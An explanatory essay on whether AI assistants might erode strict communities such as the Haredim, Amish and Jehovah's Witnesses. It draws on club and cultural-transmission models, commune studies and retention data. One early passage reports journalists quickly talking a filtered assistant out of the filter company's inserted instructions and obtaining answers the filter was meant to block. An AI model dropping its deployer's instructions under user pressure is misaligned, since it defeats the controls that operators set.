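# Will widely used AI assistants erode minority moral communities?

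## The question and the communities it concerns

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT, that answer questions in ordinary language. Hundreds of millions of people use them every week, and some of their questions are about right and wrong. Some small communities, such as the Amish, Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) Jews and Jehovah's Witnesses, live by demanding norms that most people around them reject. These communities depend on their young people taking moral questions to parents, teachers and clergy who share those norms, and an assistant gives young people another place to ask. Most of the evidence on whether this will weaken the norms over a generation or two is indirect.

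Spiriton (2026), in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, a report for the Israeli newsroom Shomrim, describes Malki, a 21-year-old who grew up in a very insular Hasidic community and left it about a year earlier. Her parents were trying to marry her off quickly when she began to use an assistant. She first asked it about everyday matters, and later asked what follows from never touching a member of the opposite sex, how a large family affects people psychologically, and whether she was allowed to be angry with her parents. People in a community like hers are expected to take such questions to a mother, a teacher or a rabbi, but Malki had not. She told Spiriton that when she had dared to think about such things before, "it was only with myself."

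That last detail makes her case harder to interpret. Without the assistant, it seems she would have kept silent rather than talked to a rabbi. She was also thinking about leaving before she used it, so it may have sped up her departure, or made it less lonely, without causing it. Whether her leaving was a loss is a separate question. People who are glad for Malki and people who grieve with her parents should still be able to agree on how many cases like hers there are.

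### Terms

A *minority moral community* is a group, religious or secular, whose members share moral norms that most of the surrounding society does not follow. Committed vegans and the Amish are examples. A *strict community* is a minority moral community whose norms require members to give up a lot of time, money, freedom or outside reputation. The financial cost can be large. Many Haredi men study religious texts full time instead of taking jobs. The *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) puts the Haredi poverty rate at 33 percent in 2023, compared with 14 percent for the rest of Israel's Jewish population.

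*Default behaviour* is how an assistant answers when neither the user nor the company deploying it has told it whose values to follow. An experiment by Shomrim's journalists shows where the edge of this definition lies. They sat down at a public computer in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city, behind the strictest level of religious content filtering. The filter company says that it inserts its own instructions into the AI, so the assistant on that machine was not, at the start, in its default state. Within a few minutes the journalists had talked it out of those instructions. Writing as a yeshiva student attracted to men, they got reassurance and a warning about conversion therapy. To a question about hurting one's family by leaving, the reply included the line "you also deserve to live your truth." (A user who types that he studies in a yeshiva has told the assistant who he is. He has not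 told it to answer as his rabbi would.)

Most Haredi rabbis oppose military enlistment, but the assistant argued for it from Jewish law, citing the rule that in a commanded war even a groom leaves his chamber. A default answer can therefore contradict a community's authorities in the community's own vocabulary. The journalists were trying to break the filter and chose which replies to print, so their test shows that a Haredi user can get such answers, but not how often this happens.

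*Value homogenization* is a fall in the variety of values that people hold. Much of the technical literature uses "homogenization" to mean a fall in the variety of what models write. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) defines it as the collapse of a model's outputs into whatever is normative, and attributes this to two causes. Models over-produce the dominant patterns in their training data and drop the rare ones, which researchers call mode collapse. Later training to make the models safe and helpful then narrows the range further. Rios-Sialer fears that this will eventually reduce people's ability to imagine alternatives, but that effect is a hypothesis, since people can read the same text and disagree with it. Variety among people can also fall in one place while it grows in another. If every strict community became more uniform and less like its neighbours, a society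 could have more moral variety overall while each member encountered less of it.

### The communities

The Amish are Christians of Anabaptist descent who travel by horse and buggy, limit their use of technology, and live in church districts of 20 to 40 households. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish adults and children lived in North America as of June 2026, almost 60 percent of them in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Indiana. The population doubles about every 20 years, almost entirely because families are large and most of the children join the church.

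Haredi Jews organise life around Torah study and strict observance of Jewish law, or halacha, as their rabbis interpret it. Two large branches are the Hasidim, who follow hereditary leaders, and the "Lithuanian" communities, which centre on yeshivas (religious academies). Staetsky (2024), in *A “Demographic Hybrid”*, estimates that there were 2.3 million Haredim worldwide in mid-2023, of whom about 771,000 lived in the United States. Cahaner and Malach count 1,452,350 in Israel in 2025, or 14.3 percent of the country's population.

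Jehovah's Witnesses emerged in nineteenth-century America and differ from most churches over the nature of Jesus and biblical prophecy. Religion News Service describes them as almost alone in their beliefs about blood transfusion. The group's *2025 Grand Totals* lists a peak of 9,205,326 "publishers" (people who actively preach) and 304,643 baptisms in the year to August 2025. About 1.3 million Witnesses live in the United States.

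Kibbutzim are a mostly secular example. Zionist migrants from Europe founded the first of these Israeli collective villages in the early twentieth century, on the principle that members share property and income equally whatever work they do. There are about 270 kibbutzim, and less than two percent of Israel's population lives in them (Al-Monitor, 2023).

### Membership, observance and authority

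*Persistence* is a community's survival over generations, and it has three parts: how well the community keeps its members, how closely they keep its norms, and how much they still defer to its authorities. *Erosion* is a lasting fall in any of these. The usual measure of membership is *retention*, the share of children raised in the community who remain in it as adults.

Population growth is a poor measure of retention. Haredi women in Israel averaged 6.5 births each in 2021–2023. If two children from such a family left the community, the four or five who stayed would still be at least twice as many as their parents. The Haredi population grew from 950,000 to 1,450,000 in a decade, but many people could still have left during that time.

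Head counts also mix membership with observance, in ways that differ by community. The Amish estimate leaves out groups that drive cars, so a congregation that gave up the buggy would drop out of the count even if it kept all its members. A Witness who stops preaching is no longer counted as a publisher, whatever she believes. Staetsky's sources for Haredim include school rolls, communal directories and neighbourhoods as well as what people call themselves in surveys, so a man who has privately stopped believing can remain listed for the rest of his life.

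A community can keep its members while one of its norms weakens. Cahaner and Malach report that internet use among Haredim in Israel rose from 28 percent in 2008 to 69 percent, while the population grew rapidly. They list this as a "notable improvement", though rabbis had fought the internet. The kibbutzim changed much more. The Forward's *The Kibbutz at 100* reports that by the beginning of 2010, 192 of them had become "renewing" kibbutzim, which pay members different wages, and that the reforms brought in money and residents. In a survey reported by the Jerusalem Institute, 7 percent of members often considered leaving, down from 18 percent in 2002. The Jerusalem Post points out that the villages did not become ordinary suburbs. But equal sharing has become rare. Getz and Goldemberg (2026), in the Hebrew-language survey *קיבוצים שיתופיים ושיזוריים*, found 33 kibbutzim still wholly or partly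 communal at the end of 2025, 12.5 percent of the total, down from 39 five years earlier.

Seven of those 33 follow what Getz and Goldemberg call the "woven" model, which shows how a norm can die out without anyone abandoning it. Veteran members may go on sharing equally, but new members all join on the newer terms, so the number of people living communally can only shrink. A count of residents would not show this change. They expect the woven kibbutz to be a long transition towards the renewed one.

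Sometimes the authority itself loosens the norm. On 20 March 2026 the Governing Body of Jehovah's Witnesses let members decide whether to have their own blood stored and returned to them, according to AABB's *Jehovah’s Witnesses to Permit Autologous Blood Transfusion* (2026). On 18 September, Jehovah’s Witnesses' *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components* also left red cells, white cells, plasma and platelets from another person to individual conscience, but kept the refusal of whole blood. A Witness who accepts platelets today breaks no rule, though she would have in January. Observance of the old norm will presumably fall, but the members who change their practice will still be following their leaders. The leaders have also given members some of their authority over the decision. "Each Christian must make his own personal decision," said Geoffrey Jackson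 of the Governing Body, in an Associated Press report carried by WPLG as *Jehovah’s Witnesses allow blood-derived products but keep ban on whole-blood transfusions* (2026). Membership was growing by 2.5 percent a year before the change, and nothing in these announcements connects the change with AI.

Authority can also weaken while the other two remain intact. Binyamin Chuta, a Haredi arbiter of Jewish law whom Spiriton interviewed, says that some people already consult AI in place of their rabbi. Such a person has not left the community, and he may be asking because he wants to keep the law. But Chuta argues that an assistant lays out every opinion, "and then you'll just end up doing whatever is easiest for you," whereas a rabbi gives one ruling and keeps the dissenting views to himself. This is an opponent's prediction, but it describes how a loss of authority could lead to a loss of observance.

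### How assistants differ from television and web search

Strict communities have dealt with new media before. Television shows every viewer the same programme, usually on a set the rest of the household can see. A web search returns pages that strangers wrote for other readers, and the user has to choose among them. An assistant answers the user's exact question in private (from the family, at least), and the user can reply "yes, but in my case" and get another answer. Malki, who had used the web for some time before she tried an assistant, says, "I had internet access before that, but it wasn't the same thing."

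Assistants also give advice in a tone that invites people to act on it. A contributor to Christianity Today's *Christians Are Asking ChatGPT About God. Is This Different From Googling?* (2023) describes instant, authoritative answers replacing the endless scroll through articles, though the contributor had built a rival Bible chatbot and so had a reason to stress the difference. A writer in J. The Jewish News of Northern California describes a model that took nine seconds to answer a question of Jewish law with four ways to make the act permissible, the last of them to consult a local Orthodox rabbi. The writer believes that people are already primed to treat such output as a *psak*, a binding ruling. The writer cites a March 2025 survey in which 52 percent of American adults used AI weekly, but this does not show that they defer to it. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026)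 offers more relevant evidence. It found that more religious people were more open to moral advice from AI, chiefly because they seek moral guidance from many sources anyway. However, people can be open to advice without obeying it, and the finding concerns religious people in general rather than members of strict communities.

AI assistants also reach a huge number of people; Zheng et al. cite 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in early 2026. Television had huge audiences too, but a minister could watch a programme that worried him and answer it from the pulpit the following week. He cannot see what an assistant told each member of his congregation, even though it probably answered them all in much the same way.

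Assistants are also harder to keep out. The Bnei Brak computers used to allow only email and government websites, and a list of permitted sites is enough when the objectionable material is at a known address. An assistant's answers do not exist until someone asks for them, so a list of sites cannot filter them. Users do not always need a computer, either. Spiriton reports that rabbis in the United States held an emergency meeting and decreed a day of fasting and prayer after phone numbers circulated that let callers question an AI from any handset. I suspect the main difficulty is work, because few families ever needed a television to earn a living, but they may need an assistant.

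David, a 32-year-old from a Lithuanian community, told Spiriton that several friends had uninstalled their stricter filters because the filters crippled the AI tools they used for work.

Assistants also differ from television in a way that could help minority moral communities. A community can deploy an assistant and at least try to tell it whose values to apply, such as those of a particular rabbi, which nobody could do with a television channel.

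### Three forecasts

In the erosion scenario, members, especially young ones, ask an assistant questions they would once have taken to clergy or kept to themselves, and its answers lean towards the majority's norms. Over the years, more of them leave, or stay but observe less. They would probably become less deferential to their community's authorities before they began leaving in greater numbers.

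In one possible outcome, communities adapt with little loss. They set their own terms for using assistants, much as the head of David's yeshiva distinguishes between using the internet for a living and using it for shopping. They give up some norms but defend the ones that mark who belongs. Retention and the central observances change little, even if members consult their leaders about fewer things.

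Some communities could become more isolated by shutting out general-purpose assistants and supplying their own. In 2023, a Hasidic rabbi in New York launched a chatbot with answers based on Jewish law, days after the rabbinical court of the Skver Hasidim had banned AI (i24NEWS, *Check out Kosher.Chat, ChatGPT's Jewish-themed competitor*, 2023). Children who get their lessons and advice from such a system could encounter fewer outside views than their parents did, a scenario that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has developed. More members would then stay, observance would rise, and the community would grow more distant from everyone else.

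## Theories of how costly norms survive

Some of the most demanding communities have lasted for centuries, though one might expect them to lose members to communities that ask less. Social scientists disagree about why. They credit the demands themselves, the visible line between insiders and outsiders, the people members spend time with, the efforts of parents, and the example believers set. An AI assistant would disrupt some of these much more than others.

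### Clubs and free riders

The best-known explanation comes from economics. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, treated a religion as a club whose members provide most of its benefits to one another. Hymns sound better when everyone sings, and a fund for sick members pays out only if healthy ones pay in. Such benefits, which economists call collective goods, attract free riders, who enjoy them but contribute little.

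In *Religious Clubs*, Carvalho (2018) uses the Summer of Love to illustrate the problem. In 1967 college students took over part of San Francisco and gave away food, clothing and medical care. The next year they came back, along with people who wanted the free things but had no interest in the movement's ideals, and the movement collapsed.

Carvalho points out that religious groups often cannot charge fees or punish members who contribute little, because leaders have trouble monitoring contributions and many groups have taboos about using money as an incentive. But leaders can see what people wear, eat and drive. In Iannaccone's model, strange rules about such things screen out people who want only the benefits, because those people find the rules too burdensome. The rules also make life outside the group less rewarding for everyone who stays, so a man whose clothes and diet make him awkward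 company elsewhere will spend more time with the group.

An example with invented numbers shows how a useless rule can leave people better off. In a group of ten, five committed members each give ten hours a week and five half-committed members each give two. Every member gains three points for each hour that the average member contributes and loses one point for each hour of his own. The average is six hours, so everyone gains 18 points. After subtracting the points lost for their own hours, each committed member is left with 8 and each half-committed member with 16.

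The group then adopts a rule of distinctive dress. The rule takes 5 points from a committed member, who spends most of his time among people who dress the same way, and 25 from a half-committed member, whose job and friends are elsewhere. All five half-committed members leave. None of them would gain by being the only one to stay, because he would end up with −1. The average contribution rises to ten hours and the benefit to 30 points. Each remaining member loses 10 points for his time and 5 for the rule, which leaves him with 15, nearly twice what he had before.

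If the rule took more than 12 points from each committed member, they would be worse off than they were with the free riders, and above 20 they would leave too. Only those who stay gain from the rule. If life outside the group counts as zero, the ten people's combined total falls from 120 points before the rule to 75 after it.

Iannaccone's 1994 paper, *Why Strict Churches Are Strong*, applied the argument to congregations. Strictness forces people to take part fully or not at all. He writes that it "increases commitment, raises levels of participation" and lets a group offer its members more (quoted in Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches*, 2008).

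Iannaccone and three other economists later tested these mechanisms in a laboratory. Participants chose which group to join, and could keep their money or put it into a group fund that multiplied it. According to Oxford University Press's blog (2013), a dollar kept in a "high sacrifice" group was worth only fifty-five cents. Some people chose such groups anyway. Carvalho reports that both mechanisms appeared, especially screening, and that members ended up better off. The experiment shows that people will accept a pointless sacrifice to get better companions. It cannot show that the Amish keep the buggy for this reason. The model as a whole also fits people who choose to join a group better than people who are born into one.

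The model also does not imply that better outside opportunities always weaken strict groups. Carvalho and Mark Koyama extended it to let members contribute either time or money. Leaders do best by demanding time and discouraging outside activity when outside work pays badly, and by relaxing the rules and accepting donations when it pays well. Carvalho and Koyama use this to explain why, after European states lifted legal restrictions on Jews in the nineteenth century, a liberal Reform movement grew in Germany while an ultra-Orthodox movement stricter than traditional Judaism emerged in eastern Europe. McBride (2005) likewise models denominations as choosing how strict to be as they compete for people who want different amounts of strictness. In models like these, changes in the outside world can alter a group's rules as well as its membership.

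### The cost of leaving

The rules that screen entrants also make it harder for members to leave. An *exit cost* is what a member loses by leaving, including family ties, work, housing and knowledge of how to live outside. Members who would prefer life elsewhere will still stay if they would lose more by leaving than they would gain. Some of this cost comes from deliberate punishment, as when the Amish or Jehovah's Witnesses shun former members, but much of it builds up without anyone intending it. For example, a man who has spent twenty years studying Talmud and none studying mathematics has skills and friendships that help him a great deal in his own neighbourhood but little outside it.

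High barriers to exit keep people in a community even when they are no longer convinced of its norms. Retention can therefore hold steady while observance and deference decline in private. These barriers also work against screening, because they mostly keep in the half-committed members whom a strict rule would otherwise have driven out.

An assistant could make some parts of leaving a community easier. It can explain how to rent a flat, apply for a job or make up for missing school years, and a member can ask without alerting anyone. It cannot restore a member's relationship with relatives who cut off contact. If most people stay because of their families, practical advice will make little difference to how many leave, though it may greatly help those who leave anyway.

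### Boundaries and visible markers

The Norwegian anthropologist Fredrik Barth was more interested in how customs mark membership than in what they cost. In his introduction to *Ethnic Groups and Boundaries* (1969), he argued that a group persists by maintaining a boundary with its neighbours, even though the customs inside that boundary can change a great deal. The boundary consists of the practices, such as dress, language, diet and marriage rules, by which a community marks who belongs. People trade, talk and even move across it without dissolving it. In the same book, Gunnar Haaland describes Fur farmers in western Sudan who built up herds of cattle, joined the nomadic Baggara and came to count as Baggara, while the two groups stayed distinct.

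On this view, a community can safely give up a lot if it keeps the practices that mark its boundary. Jehovah's Witnesses who accept platelets, as their leaders have allowed since September 2026, have changed a custom, but refusing whole blood still sets them apart. The theory is weak because its defenders can always say afterwards that whatever a group gave up was never part of the boundary. A fair test would require naming the boundary practices in advance.

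Visible markers can also protect norms when members are among strangers. Carvalho argues that this is one reason educated, working Muslim women have taken up the veil. People expect strict behaviour from a woman in a headscarf, and she would stand out in a bar, so she can study or work outside her community while remaining committed to its norms. This protection depends on other people seeing the marker. Nobody else is present in a private conversation with an assistant, so a headscarf or a black hat does not discourage its wearer from asking questions they are not supposed to ask.

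In Carvalho's model of veiling, parents can control behaviour from outside, through dress, or from inside, through religious education. If a government bans the veil, parents may put more into religious education, and the community can become more religious. Families that use a filter to keep assistants out also lose an outside control when a phone gets around the filter, and parents might respond by putting more into religious education too.

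### Company and conflict

The sociologist Peter Berger argued in *The Sacred Canopy* (1967) that belief depends on conversation, and that a view of the world seems real to people only as long as those around them treat it as real. He called this social support a *plausibility structure*. A child in a village where everyone keeps the Sabbath does not think of keeping it as a matter of opinion. If half the neighbours stop, keeping it becomes a choice that needs reasons, even if none of them argues against it.

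Eswaran's *Competition and Performance in the Marketplace for Religion* (2015) cites Berger for the view that competition among religions undermines belief. Iannaccone, Rodney Stark and Roger Finke hold the opposite view, that competition gives people more variety and keeps religious organisations from becoming lazy. By 1999 Berger had given up the broader idea that modern life makes societies secular, but he still thought that living among many beliefs made faith less certain.

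Carvalho's model combines Berger's concern with the club theory. Some people want to hold an unusual belief, but schools and the media instil the mainstream one without any effort on their part. They join a group and spend some of their time there on prayer or study, which may or may not instil the unusual belief. Each member then meets another at random and adopts whatever that member believes. Because each member's belief depends on the others' effort, each is tempted to leave the effort to them. The group therefore has to require a minimum of participation. It also has to keep outsiders out of these meetings, because contact with them undoes the members' effort. In this model, an assistant that gives mainstream answers would count as an outsider.

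Christian Smith, another sociologist, drew a very different lesson from American evangelicals. For *American Evangelicalism* (1998), he and his colleagues conducted a national survey and many interviews. They found that evangelicals scored higher on most measures of religious vitality than both fundamentalists, who kept more apart from secular society, and liberal Protestants, who were more at home in it. Smith's *subcultural identity theory* holds that people learn who they are partly from whom they disagree with, so conflict with outsiders can strengthen a group as long as it does not overwhelm it. According to the theory, people need only a small circle who share their beliefs, not a whole society.

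The survey was taken at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether conflict made people committed or committed people saw more conflict. Evangelicals are also numerous, and their norms are much less demanding than those of the Amish. However, Olson (2006) describes research showing a wider pattern that fits Smith's account: members of religious groups are more committed where their group makes up a smaller share of the population. He offers an explanation that does not involve conflict. Congregations with high turnover have more committed members at any given time, even if their leaders do nothing to raise commitment, probably because less committed members leave. If so, a community that loses half-hearted members to an assistant's influence could look more devout afterwards, even though nobody in it had become more devout.

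### Parents and everyone else

The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier follow a norm from one generation to the next. In the model of Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, a child first learns from his parents, which they call *vertical transmission*. The parents succeed in passing on trait *i* with probability *d*. If they fail, the child copies someone else chosen at random, which is *oblique transmission*, and that person has the trait with probability *q*. The chance that the child ends up with the parents' trait is therefore

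*d* + (1 − *d*)*q*.

Parents decide how much effort to put into *d*. They love their children but judge the children's lives by their own values, so they want the children to share their trait. Teaching takes time and money, and it makes a difference only if the child would otherwise have picked up the other trait, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. Parents therefore raise *d* until its marginal cost equals (1 − *q*)Δ*V*, where Δ*V* is how much they prefer a child like themselves. Parents who share their trait with 5 percent of society have more reason to teach than those who share it with 95 percent, because their children are less likely to pick it up from others. As a group shrinks, its parents try harder, and in this version of the model neither trait ever disappears.

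An earlier paper, *Beyond the Melting Pot* (2000), extends the argument to marriage. Minorities also search harder for spouses who share their trait, since a mixed couple has more trouble passing it on. The paper uses this to explain a failed forecast. In the 1960s sociologists expected Orthodox Jews in America to assimilate, partly because they extended intermarriage trends in a straight line, but a study of Orthodox communities in New York a decade later found a "cultural Renaissance". Anyone who extends trends in AI use this way could make the same mistake.

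Minorities do not always survive in these models. The 2001 paper includes a case, "It takes a village to raise a child", in which teaching at home works only if the child also meets a role model outside the home who has the same trait. Children in a very small group seldom meet one, so their parents' teaching mostly fails and the parents put less effort into it. Any group below a certain share of the population dies out.

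The simplest version of the model also overstates how well minorities do. In it, a group's long-run share of the population depends only on how much its parents care about passing on their way of life, compared with other parents. If Amish parents cared as much as everyone else, the model predicts that the Amish would end up as half the population. The model is better at predicting which way parents will respond than how much their response will help a community last.

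### An assistant as one more source

The Amish are about one in a thousand people in the United States and Canada (*q* ≈ 0.001), but their children learn disproportionately from other Amish people. Bisin and Verdier (2026), in *Economic Models of Identity Formation and Cultural Transmission*, account for this with a term *s*, the degree to which parents segregate the child's surroundings. The chance of meeting someone with the trait is then *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*. If *s* is 0.95, that chance is about 0.95 even for a very small group. In the calculation that follows, *q* stands for this adjusted figure, the trait's share among the people and other sources that the child learns from.

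The calculation is only an illustration. Bisin and Verdier do not discuss assistants, and nobody has measured these numbers. If *d* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.95, retention is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.98. Suppose a quarter of outside influence then comes from an assistant that backs the community a tenth of the time. The new *q* is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.1, or about 0.74, and retention falls to about 0.90, so about ten children in a hundred leave instead of two.

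The community would still grow quickly. At six children per couple, retention of one third is enough to keep numbers steady, since two of the six replace their parents. With retention of 0.98 the community grows 2.9-fold in a generation, and with 0.90 it grows 2.7-fold. After three generations it would be about a quarter smaller than it would otherwise have been, but some nineteen times its original size. Even if the assistant replaced every other outside influence, retention would be 0.64 and the population would nearly double each generation. For numbers to fall, teaching at home would have to fail or families would have to become much smaller. (Large families are themselves one of the norms at stake.)

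In general, retention falls by (1 − *d*) × *w* × (*q* − *a*), where *w* is the assistant's share of outside influence and *a* is how often it backs the community. The loss is therefore largest for the most insulated groups. If a family of committed vegans has the same *d* of 0.6 but their children learn from a society in which only 5 percent agree with them, an assistant that backs veganism a tenth of the time is slightly more favourable than that society, and retention rises from 0.620 to 0.625. The same formula suggests that an assistant built by an insulated community would be useful mainly as a replacement for a general-purpose one, since even backing the community every time would raise retention only from 0.98 to 0.985.

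Parents might respond by teaching more, as the model implies they should. The chance that outside influence goes against them has risen from 5 percent to 26 percent, so teaching now matters about five times as much. How far they raise *d* depends on how quickly teaching gets harder. If the effort needed for a small increase in *d* is proportional to *d*/(1 − *d*), they raise it from 0.6 to about 0.89, and retention recovers to 0.97. But parents may not know what their children ask an assistant, and they can't respond to a change they don't know about. An assistant could also reduce *d* directly, if children ask it questions they would otherwise have asked their parents. If *d* were 0.4 instead of 0.6 and parents did not respond, retention would be 0.84.

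The model leaves out a good deal. In it, a child either has the trait or does not, so it cannot represent someone who stays in the community but observes half its rules and ignores its rabbis. Children copy what they hear without evaluating it. All outside sources have equal influence, though a schoolteacher whom a child sees every day surely has more influence than a stranger. Adults never gain or lose the trait, leaving carries no penalty, and leaders and rules have no effect.

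Bisin and Verdier's 2026 survey does allow for children reacting to their surroundings. Members of a minority who oppose the mainstream can work to reaffirm that identity. This may make meeting people like themselves more rewarding, or meeting other people less painful. If the second effect is larger, members reaffirm their identity more when it is rare, much as Smith would expect. The survey cites British data on ethnic minorities, whose strong ethnic and religious identities generally formed this way. If the first effect is larger, an identity fades as it becomes rarer. Which effect is larger probably differs between communities.

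### Teaching by example

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich asked why children believe only some of what adults tell them. In a 2009 paper in *Evolution and Human Behavior*, he argued that because speakers can easily say things they don't believe and may want to mislead, people have evolved to look for *credibility-enhancing displays*, actions that would be too costly for the speaker if he did not believe what he says. Someone who says that a blue mushroom is safe to eat is more convincing once he has eaten one. Henrich's mathematical model shows that a belief and a costly practice can sustain each other, because believers perform the practice and children who watch them acquire the belief.

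Henrich thus explains fasting, celibacy and sacrifice differently from Iannaccone. In Iannaccone's club model, a costly rule works by keeping out free riders, and would do so even if no child saw anyone obey it. Henrich thinks it works mainly by influencing children who see adults obey it. Jonathan Lanman and Michael Buhrmester found some support for this in a 2017 study of Americans. Those who remembered their parents acting on their faith were more likely to believe in God as adults, even after controlling for how much the parents had talked about religion. But the study relied on adults' memories of childhood, and believers may remember their parents as more devout than they were.

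An assistant can only talk. It cannot fast, give up a career or sit with the dying, so on Henrich's theory it should be bad at passing on norms that require sacrifice. This applies to assistants that communities build as well as to general-purpose ones. Hearing a program recite a rabbi's rulings is a poor substitute for watching the rabbi live by them, and the program could do harm if it took up time that a boy would have spent with the rabbi.

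The protection is probably one-sided. Persuading a teenager to give up something she wants takes much more credibility than telling her she may have it. Many of the majority's norms are less demanding than her parents' norms, so an assistant that is bad at persuading her to accept a demanding norm could still be effective at giving her permission to drop one. People also trust sources that have been right before. A student who has had an assistant's help with algebra for three years may listen to it about marriage, even though it has never sacrificed anything.

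### What the theories predict about assistants

The theories lead to different expectations, and each would be in trouble if certain things happened.

| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Club model | Leaders relax bans on assistants where members need them for well-paid work, and keep or tighten them elsewhere | Bans bear no relation to what members do for a living |
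| Exit costs | Most of the additional leavers are people who had already stopped believing | Most were firm believers before they used an assistant |
| Boundary theory | Everyday customs change, while dress, language and marriage rules hold | Marriage outside the group rises before other customs change |
| Plausibility structures | Certainty and deference fall even where assistants are polite and even-handed | Members who begin to use assistants heavily stay as certain as before |
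| Subcultural identity theory | Open conflict over AI raises commitment | Commitment falls fastest where leaders fight AI hardest |
| Transmission model | The most insulated communities lose most, unless parents notice and teach harder | Communities that already mix with outsiders lose just as much |
| Credibility-enhancing displays | Assistants change what people say they think more than they lead anyone to take on a costly practice | People take up demanding practices after nothing but conversation with an assistant |

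Berger and Smith disagree most sharply about an assistant that is courteous to everyone. For Berger, a fair summary of six positions is enough to turn a certainty into one option among several. Binyamin Chuta's preference for a rabbi's single ruling reflects a similar worry. In Smith's theory, a community needs an opponent, and it is hard to hate a patient program that helps with homework. Leaders can try to make the assistant an opponent, as the American rabbis did when they decreed a fast. If Smith is right, such campaigns protect a community more than the filters do, because they give members something to oppose.

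The club model and the transmission model differ on bans. In the transmission model, a ban that people obey only helps retention, because it keeps *q* high. In the club model, a ban also hurts members, and the harm grows as assistants become more useful at work. In the example of the ten members, the dress rule took 5 points from each committed person, who could bear losing up to 12. If going without an assistant takes another 10 in wages, the total loss of 15 leaves them worse off than the free riders did. Their leaders would do better to allow assistants at work and use a less burdensome rule to keep the half-committed out.

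Researchers would also have to choose their comparison groups carefully. Members who turn to an assistant may have had doubts already, as Malki did, so heavy users would probably be less observant than other members even if the assistant had no effect. To test the table's predictions about certainty and departures, researchers would need to observe the same people before and after they begin to use an assistant. The predictions about bans and marriage are easier to check, because communities announce their rules and hold their weddings in public.

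## Historical and demographic records of strict communities

Nineteenth-century Americans founded hundreds of communes, and most of them failed within a few years. Their records can help test whether demanding rules help a group last. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) studied 83 of these communes, 30 religious and 53 secular. They counted how many demands from a list each commune made of its members, such as giving up alcohol, tobacco or contact with outsiders, fasting, or wearing the commune's own dress. Religious communes made more than twice as many demands as secular ones. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but the number of demands made no difference to how long secular communes lasted.

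The club model predicts the result for religious communes but not the one for secular communes, since a burdensome rule should drive free riders out of both. Sosis later suggested that members of a secular group judge a rule by whether it is useful, and drop or resent it when it isn't, while believers who think God wants the rule can't test it that way. Modern evidence also suggests that heavy demands on members do little for secular groups. *Cost do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups* (2018) compared 11 of them, including four demanding American college fraternities, and found that the demands did not account for how much members trusted one another.

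The pattern could also come from gaps in the records. Historians know most about communes that lasted. A settlement that broke up after eighteen months may have had a dozen rules that nobody wrote down, so it would score low on both demands and longevity. The same bias should have produced the pattern among secular communes, but most of them failed so early that their lifespans varied little. Several of the longest-lived religious communes, such as Harmony, Zoar and Amana, were also German-speaking sects whose members had faced hostility together before they crossed the Atlantic. That shared history could have produced both their strict rules and their longevity.

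Kanter's earlier comparison of 30 American communes, *Commitment and Social Organization* (1968), has the same difficulty. She distinguished commitment to staying in a group, to its other members and to its norms, and counted as successes the nine communes that lasted at least 25 years. The successes more often made members give up possessions and cut outside ties. But all nine were religious, so her data cannot separate the effect of the demands from that of the faith. John Hall reanalysed the data in 1988 and found a strong link between religion and survival. Stephan and Stephan (1973) studied 143 communes and found that 63 percent of the religious ones lasted ten years, against 17 percent of the secular ones.

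Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, challenged this near-consensus with modern data. They took 454 communes from a 1995 directory and checked which still existed in 2000. Eighty-six percent of the religious communes had survived, compared with 78 percent of the others. Once they controlled for size, age, land ownership and other factors, religion no longer had a statistically significant effect. Neither did a joining fee, shared income or a rural location, the three measures of how much a commune demanded of its members. Owning the land multiplied the odds of survival by about two and a half.

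Their result is weaker than it sounds. In their final model, religion still raised the odds of survival by nearly half, but only 233 communes had complete data, which is too few to tell a modest benefit from none. A commune's age is also partly a result of whatever has kept it going, so adjusting for age can hide some of religion's effect. The directory included vegetarians sharing a city loft but left out the strictest groups, such as monasteries, Hutterite colonies and any group that stops members from leaving, so the study provides little evidence about strictness.

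Commune studies also measure how long an organisation lasts, which is different from retention. The Shakers demanded celibacy and have survived since the eighteenth century by taking in converts and orphans, though only a handful are left. Communities such as the Amish depend on their own children for new members.

### How many Amish children stay

Elizabethtown College reports that at least 85 percent of Amish children join the church as young adults. Cory Anderson, a demographer who studies the Amish, gives about the same figure in an interview with Penn State and says Amish women have an average of 6.1 children.

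These numbers are roughly consistent with the growth of the Amish population. If 85 percent of 6.1 children stay, each couple raises 5.2 Amish adults, 2.6 times its own number. If mothers give birth at an average age of 29, such a population doubles in about 21 years. The Amish actually double about every 20. If only 60 percent stayed, doubling would take more than 30 years. Converts barely affect the calculation. According to Amish America's *Only 154 People Have Joined the Amish in Nearly a Century*, Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff searched 71 church directories and found 154 outsiders who had joined over nearly a century, many of whom later left.

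Retention has not always been this high. Greksa and Korbin (2002), in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, used a 1993 directory from the settlement around Geauga County, Ohio, in which parents reported what became of their adult children. The figures below combine their results for men and women.

| Born | Adult children | No longer Amish |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–1937 | 181 | 31% |
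| 1938–1947 | 467 | 17% |
| 1948–1957 | 785 | 11% |
| 1958–1967 | 1,036 | 5% |

The youngest group were between 25 and 35, so a few more may have left later, but most people who leave do so as young adults. Greksa and Korbin also classed some people as non-Amish when their parents had given no information, which makes the losses look larger than they were. Neither problem comes close to explaining a fall from 31 percent to 5 percent. Losses fell similarly in the settlement around Elkhart and LaGrange counties in Indiana, from about 18 percent to 5 percent.

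Over the same decades the Geauga Amish came into much more contact with outsiders. The share of household heads who farmed fell from 31 percent in 1973 to 17 percent in 1993, and many of the rest worked in factories and lumber yards with non-Amish colleagues. Farmers' children were no more likely to stay Amish than the children of factory and construction workers. But an earlier study in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, found that non-farmers' children were 5.7 times as likely to leave as farmers' children, so the effect of a father's work seems to depend on the place or the period.

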